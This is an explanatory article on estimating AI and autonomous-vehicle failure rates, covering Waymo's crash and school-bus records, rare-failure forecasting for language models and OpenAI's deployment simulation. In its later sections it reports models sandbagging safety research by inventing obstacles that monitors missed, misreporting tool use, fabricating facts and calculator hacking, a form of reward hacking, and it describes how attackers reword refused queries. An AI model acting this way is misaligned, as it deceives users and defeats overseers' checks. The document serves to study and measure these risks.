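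Waymo counts three crashes in its most serious category but doesn't report how many were fatal, and it says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. The upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and about 1.7 if one was. Neither bound shows that the cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, though the large fall in serious crashes makes that likely.

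Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of driverless cars before release, because the fleets of 2016 would have needed decades or centuries to drive enough miles. Waymo got enough miles mostly by carrying passengers, but this means the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about common causes of death, but they can't include crashes that only a driverless car would have.

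Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. A bound calculated from all 271.3 million miles describes the average across those versions, and the latest one may have driven only a few million miles in which a fault could appear.

### School buses and a software update

In August 2025 Waymo released a software update that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on while its lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, NHTSA, dates the first known case to 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the update.

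NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report, which showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as students got off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July.

Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they were also investigating. They found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault but no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in the crash rates above.

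The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November, after the district had documented 19 violations, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied or would. In late January the district was still asking, and had by then counted 23 violations. Waymo had chosen to lower the hazard rate with new software rather than cut exposure to zero during the most dangerous hours, as the district wanted.

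The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the federal accident investigator's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), five other vehicles passed the same bus. A hazard rate for Waymo has to include mistakes by its remote staff as well as its software.

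In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The repair was clearly incomplete, but it may still have lowered the rate of incidents. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair has lasted almost a year, with more miles driven per month. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holiday, when far fewer school buses run.

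Exposure here should be measured in encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks come to one per 1,200 encounters, and at 9,000 a week, one per 5,300. The true rate is higher if some violations went unrecorded, which is probable because the Austin cases came to light through cameras mounted on the buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

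Waymo dealt differently with a fault on freeways. Its cars drove into construction zones there 13 times, and on 19 May 2026 it withdrew them from freeways, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. It updated the software only in the second half of June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Stopping all freeway driving ended the harm at once and gave Waymo time to find a repair.

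### AI incident counts have no denominator

The AI Incident Database has no equivalent of miles driven, so the 55% rise in its entries from 2024 to 2025 could come from changes in exposure, the hazard rate or the share of failures that get recorded (the detection share). The table shows two possible ways to split the rise, using invented numbers in every row except the last.

| | 2024 | 2025, if AI became safer | 2025, if AI became more dangerous |
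|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Failures per million uses | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Total failures | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of failures recorded | 2.33% | 3.02% | 1.21% |
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 | 362 |

In one case, the hazard rate falls by 40% but the total number of failures rises by a fifth, and journalists report a larger share of them. In the other, the rate rises by half and the total triples, but failures become so ordinary that fewer of them make the news.

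Use doubles in both cases, so even perfect knowledge of exposure would not tell us which had happened. Waymo's injury rate is informative because nearly all injuries are detected and NHTSA defines what the company must report. But NHTSA amended its reporting order in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so an analyst has to check whether a trend that crosses that date reflects a change in the cars or in the reporting requirements.

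Sorting incidents by type doesn't help either. Waymo has 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, yet these make up 48% of its injury crashes and only 17% of those expected from human drivers. Their share is higher because other kinds of crash have fallen even further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it makes no claim about rates from that comparison. Similarly, a rise in chatbots' share of the AI Incident Database would not show whether they had become more dangerous.

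The most direct way to tell the two cases in the table apart would be to review a random sample of uses. In a sample of 20 million, reviewers would expect to find 12 failures if AI had become safer and 30 if it had become more dangerous, which is usually a large enough difference to show which case holds. This measures the hazard rate without relying on journalists or victims to report failures, but it requires access to the developers' records and works only for failures that a reviewer can recognise from them.

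We can also use two incident collections to estimate how many incidents are in neither. Suppose one has 362 incidents, the other has 3,600, and 300 appear in both. The larger collection then contains 83% of the incidents in the smaller one. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is about 3,600/0.83, or 4,300. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

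The OECD's tracker is about the size of the larger collection in this example. But the estimate works only if both collections find their cases independently and use the same definition of an incident. The OECD and the AI Incident Database do not meet both conditions. Collections that rely on news reports also tend to include the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Failures that never reached the news would be missing from both.

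## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Waymo could measure its crash rate once its cars were carrying the public. But if one failure could kill many people, a developer needs an estimate before release, and that estimate usually comes from a few hundred or a few thousand test queries. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 3 million failures in a billion uses.

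In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test of that size. They measured how close each query came to producing a failure, then forecast failures across much larger numbers of queries from the ones that came closest.

### Elicitation probability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, and a test that collected a single answer would almost certainly record a refusal. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which in this example is one in 10,000.

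Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how often an apparently safe model has such a hidden chance of failure (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests that the models were trained to refuse, without using any tricks. For each request, they first took one answer with the model always choosing the likeliest next word, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

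| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests from a model that never failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The general finding also fits how developers make models safe. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that freshly trained models often produce undesirable answers, and that later safety training makes those answers improbable but not impossible.

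Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a set of n queries. The table shows these measures for two invented models, each given 1,000 queries. Model A has an elicitation probability of 30% on one query and one in a million on each of the rest. Model B's probability is 0.036% on every query.

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | 30% | 0.036% |
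| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once | 30% | 30% |

The aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which extends the earlier formula for at least one failure to queries with different failure probabilities. Models A and B have the same aggregate risk, but the developer of model A can remove nearly all of it by dealing with one query, while model B needs a general improvement.

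The hazard rate used in earlier sections is the average elicitation probability over all the queries people send. A few very risky queries can account for most of that average, so an accurate forecast requires good estimates of the highest probabilities.

### From ten close calls to a forecast

The method starts with an elicitation probability p for each test query and converts it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

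With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so any score the method forecasts converts back into a valid probability.

The next step uses the survival function, S(ψ), which is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S by least squares:

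log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, the researchers look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

The paper's formula for Q has log n − b where this one has log n + b. The minus sign does not follow from the preceding line, and it conflicts with the derivation in the paper's appendix.

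The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draws follow one of three families of curves. In one, the Gumbel family, log S falls in a straight line at high scores. For a curve with location μ and scale β, the line is log S = −ψ/β + μ/β, so Q = μ + β log n.

A model's riskiest queries are not guaranteed to belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Like training, drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a kind of search, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

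Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest one in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten. As the score rises from −2.63 to −2.22, log S falls from log 0.01 = −4.61 to log 0.001 = −6.91. This gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52.

For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41. The forecast for the riskiest query is exp(−exp(1.41)), or about 1.7%. With the sign printed in the paper, the forecast would be 99.6%. An error that large would have ruined the published results, so the sign is probably only a misprint.

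| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

An ordinary test of these 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

The line also implies that the elicitation probability, averaged over all possible queries, is about 1.3 in a million, or 1,300 failures in a billion queries. A developer who measured this probability perfectly for each of the 1,000 test queries and took the average would underestimate the number of failures about eightfold, because roughly nine-tenths of the expected failures come from the riskiest thousandth of all queries.

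### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the smaller set to forecast how risky the riskiest query in the larger one would be. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

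In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so the forecasts could be accurate for that sentence and still understate the chance of a harmful answer.

They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which describes all the scores with a single bell curve and estimates the extremes from its tail. Ordinary queries mostly determine the curve's shape, even though the risk lies in the few extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

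| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to about 250. The gap between the methods is much wider for behaviour frequency, which the researchers forecast only when almost no query in the test set had crossed the threshold. With larger test sets, the Gumbel method improved slightly on this measure while the log-normal fit got worse, so more data on ordinary queries evidently did not correct its estimates of the extremes.

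The Gumbel method's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in probability was less than two percentage points. Predicting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion is a thousandfold error with little practical effect.

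The direction of the error also matters, since a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The rule also gives a finite penalty to a forecast of exactly zero, whose error is infinite when measured in powers of ten.

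Jones and colleagues report a higher success rate in their paper's introduction, where 86% of forecasts fall within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts from tests of 900 queries to deployments of 90,000, while the 72% covers the full range of test and deployment sizes. The 86% is also based on relatively few forecasts, because the 100,000 queries for each substance and model are enough for only one pair of sets that large.

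In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the riskiest deployment query would be no worse than the riskiest test query would have given an error of 0.47, a factor of three. These errors are much smaller than 1.7 partly because the task was easier. The deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries, and 500 answers are too few to measure probabilities far below one in 500, which limited how wrong the forecasts could be.

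The method also worked for behaviour that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might give a customer service assistant. They then gave the same model these instructions and tested how it answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But when the researchers combined answers to several questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

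### Importance sampling

Measuring elicitation probabilities directly requires many samples. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs about a million answers to estimate that rate to within 20%. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. It draws samples from a different source in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference.

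Their source is an unsafe version of the model under test. They made it by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Here, they weakened the pattern associated with refusal. They could also blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or have the unsafe version start an answer and the original finish it. Both adjustments keep the answers close to ones the original might give. They chose the best combination using an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

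Each answer x then receives a weight equal to the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe source would:

w(x) = P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

The estimated elicitation probability is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers.

Suppose a model has only one possible harmful answer, which the original version gives once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives half the time. The weight of that answer is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct figure of one in 10,000. If the developer had taken 500 answers from the original version instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

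In this ideal case, plain sampling would need about 5 million answers for the same precision, 10,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Real models can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, and the unsafe version favours different wordings from the original, so the weights vary greatly and a few answers can dominate the sum. The estimate is right on average, but a single run can easily be too low if it misses a rare answer with a large weight.

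The saving was similar for flattering the user by agreeing with them and for inventing facts, neither of which requires a harmful request. Angell and colleagues tested each failure on 20 leading questions and found the greatest advantage over plain sampling where failures were rarest.

The evidence for the method is strongest when the probability of a harmful answer is above about one in 1,000. The check compared the method's estimates with 10,000 plain answers per request. A request with a probability of one in 1,000 yields only about ten harmful answers in that sample, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%. At one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and the comparison left out requests that produced none. Some of the method's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no practical amount of plain sampling could confirm.

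The judge's errors also limit the accuracy of the estimate. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. If the judge misses a certain kind of harm, the estimate will leave it out.

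The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so developers can use it on most leading commercial models but outsiders can't. Angell and colleagues tested it only with single questions, and only on models that answer without first reasoning at length. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations, but did not test these extensions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare failures without access to a model's internals. They generated random prompts and kept the 10% that came closest to causing the failure they were studying. They then made small changes to those prompts, kept only the new versions that were at least as close to failure, and selected the closest 10% again, repeating the process as needed. If three such selections lead to a group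 in which a third of the prompts cause the failure, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about one in 3,000.

This was roughly the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The test used 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would have found about one such answer. Answers this long mainly waste money. The researchers confirmed their estimates by direct sampling only for more common failures.

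### What counts as a failure, and which queries count

A precise estimate can still mislead if the definition of failure is wrong for the purpose. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, asked two models 90 safety-related questions 100 times each and applied three definitions of failure to the same answers.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
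|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of those and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma looks 2.5 to 11 times as unsafe as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of "unsafe". We can't determine which ratio is right by taking more samples. Someone worried about dangerous information would use the first row, while a company that needs every answer to make sense would use the last.

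The choice of queries can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to bypass the tested models' safeguards. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

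Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate such an increase, but rewording still had a large effect when the researchers sampled answers directly. They took 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 100 requests. With the original wording, 11% of requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% for the riskiest rewording. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the ways ordinary people would make the model fail.

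Eshra and colleagues found the same sensitivity with their random prompts. When they changed the source of the prompts for the same model, the estimated probability of failure changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They conclude that a model's failure rate is defined only for a particular set of queries, and they warn against treating their figures as rates in real use.

### From 1,000 queries to a billion

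Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to still work over that range, because a billion is only a little further along the same line on a logarithmic scale. But a small error in the line's slope affects the forecast more the further the line is extended. The table repeats the earlier example with different values for the riskiest test query, keeping the tenth riskiest at one in a million.

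| Riskiest of 1,000 test queries | Forecast for 100,000 queries | Forecast for 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 90% |

A different random sample of 1,000 queries could easily change the riskiest query's probability by a factor of ten. A line fitted to ten points is more stable than one drawn through two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the test set, and they give no margins of error.

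The method may also consistently overestimate risk. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would find the more effective harmful query for a given budget. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, or 79% when the true difference was more than a hundredfold. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further ahead they went. This is consistent with the shape of the line, which approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, as it would if some query almost always worked. If a filter made such a query impossible, the forecast would eventually be too high. Another of the three extreme-value families allows for a ceiling, and the researchers suggest testing which family fits best.

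Relevant queries may be a small fraction of total use. ChatGPT handled 3 billion messages a day in August 2025. If one in 100,000 asked for dangerous chemical information, that would be 30,000 requests a day, or about 11 million a year. Forecasting a year of failures from a test of 1,000 such requests would mean extrapolating to 11,000 times as many, which is further than the experiments went but much less than a millionfold.

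A forecast can also be too low if the most dangerous queries come from a group missing from the test set. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such groups when they varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For GPT-OSS 20B, 82% of the failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7, while other fractions rarely caused failures. The researchers concentrated their tests on the inputs most likely to fail and weighted the results to correct for this, which required up to 156 times fewer answers than random testing.

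Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to a group on which the model always fails. A billion queries would include about 10,000 from this group. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none, in which case the line fitted to the test's riskiest queries would not account for the group. Only a larger test or a deliberate search for failures would be likely to find it.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates predicted the risk of unseen queries well, but this was an easy test. They pooled the 7,725 rewordings and randomly assigned 30% to the test set and 70% to deployment. With 25 versions of each request, nearly every request in the deployment set also had a version in the test set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier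 than predicting the risk of new kinds of request.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many risks, and suggest building test sets from earlier use, as tests on recorded traffic do. But people use a new model for things the old one couldn't do, so even a perfect sample of past queries can miss some of the new model's failures.

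Deliberate misuse is harder still to forecast because attackers react to the answers they get, which the attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not do. In practice, an attacker can reword a query that is refused and repeat or share one that sometimes works. In the numerical example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries succeeds 1.7% of the time, so someone who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Worst-query risk therefore matters more for misuse than average risk, and the number of attempts depends on how persistent attackers are as well as how many people use the model. The formula for aggregate risk also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when copies of an agent can share what they learn.

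Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment. After a million real queries, a forecast for a billion would extrapolate by a factor of only 1,000, about as far as their experiments did, and would reflect what people were asking. The developer would still have to measure elicitation probabilities on those queries and be willing to slow the release if the predicted risk rose.

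## OpenAI's simulated deployments: predicting failure rates before release

Jones and colleagues suggested building test sets from earlier use of a model, and OpenAI now does this with ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation. An unreleased model answers real conversations recorded from its predecessor, and OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model will fail in public.

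Most safety tests say little about this rate, because their prompts are deliberately difficult and not typical of ordinary use.

### The five steps

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
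4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list of failures and freeze the graders, which are language models with written instructions for recognising each failure. The graders count the bad replies, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count bad replies in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 five messages about a tax return, and the researchers cut the conversation after the third. They give GPT-5.4 those three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and it generates a new third reply. The researchers have to drop the user's last two messages because the user wrote them after reading GPT-5.2's third reply, not GPT-5.4's.

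The method therefore tests one reply at a time, in conversations shaped by an older model's replies. It could miss failures that build up over many replies, such as the gradual reinforcement of a delusion. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

### Why the graders stay frozen

Graders improve over time and catch more failures. Suppose an old model gives 100 bad replies per 100,000 and a new one gives 70. The old grader catches half of the bad replies, and its replacement catches 90%.

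| Bad replies per 100,000 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 70 |
| Counted by the old grader | 50 | 35 |
| Counted by the new grader | 90 | 63 |

Using either grader on both models shows the true fall of 30%. But a developer who compares the old model's published figure of 50 with the new model's 63 will report a rise of 26%, and so draw the wrong conclusion about safety even though the measurement has improved. Williams and colleagues faced this problem because OpenAI had changed its graders since it published GPT-5's original test results. They recalculated those results before comparing GPT-5 with later models.

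Freezing the graders also stops researchers from redefining a failure once they know how the forecast turned out. But frozen graders can still be inaccurate. If a grader misses half of all bad replies both before and after release, the predicted failure rate can match the measured one perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

False alarms have a different effect. Like the clinicians' random misjudgements of ChatGPT's replies, they make an improvement look smaller than it is.

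A frozen grader can also miss more failures as models change. OpenAI's graders check whether a model has deceived a user by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and newer models may reveal less there. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research by abandoning working solutions or reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. If graders detect a smaller share of failures in each new model, the measured failure rate will fall even if the true rate stays the same.

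### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, for which the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved some form of dishonesty. The researchers also reconstructed the forecasts they would have made for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

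The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, everything sent through the API, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore don't cover all of OpenAI's traffic, and a model can behave quite differently through the API than in the app, as Cantor and colleagues found using questions about suicide.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real queries that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's failure rate as the prediction for the new model.

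The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so they predicted no change each time. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

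A small relative increase in a common type of failure can add more bad replies than a large relative increase in a rarer one. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hate speech more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation correctly predicted a rise. Sexual content rose by only 24%, from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000, but this added slightly more bad replies. The simulation had wrongly predicted a small fall in sexual content.

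Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI could measure in both simulated and real deployments, the real rate rose 22%, from 225 bad replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 274 for GPT-5.4. (A reply that breaks two rules counts twice.) The simulated rate fell 6%, so the method predicted the wrong direction for the total, although it was right about most individual categories. At the higher real rate, ChatGPT would have produced more bad replies even if its use had not grown.

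### Better than assuming nothing will change?

Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

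The correlation is high partly because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast that only ranks common failures above rare ones will do well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

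Williams and colleagues' formal test gave a similar result. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. If the two methods were equally good, an average result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three (p = 0.66).

The table shows some of the individual forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000.

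| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts the model knows to be false or unfounded | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A developer would want that warning and could not have got it from the old rates. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out on the formal score.

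When a failure rate hardly changes, the old rate is a hard prediction to improve on. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight. But a developer can't tell in advance which rates will change.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes. One made the difficult prompts look like less accurate predictors than they were. The other, a typo, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the old rates look like worse predictors too.

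| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the old rates | p-value against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not beat either simpler method at the usual 0.05 significance level. The final version narrowly beats the difficult prompts, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since the April figures alone would have looked much better.

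### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the intended work. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic during the period. A later test on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment showed that Williams and colleagues' automated auditor would have found it before release.

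The simulation was much worse at estimating how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At a hypothetical billion replies a day, that would mean 352,000 cases a day instead of the predicted 17,000. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been more accurate, with an estimate too low by a factor of about three.

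To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations again. Both sets of replies came from the same model and followed the same messages, so any difference in failure rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Most of the calculator-hacking error remained, so differences between what people had asked GPT-5.2 and what they asked GPT-5.4 were not the main cause. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

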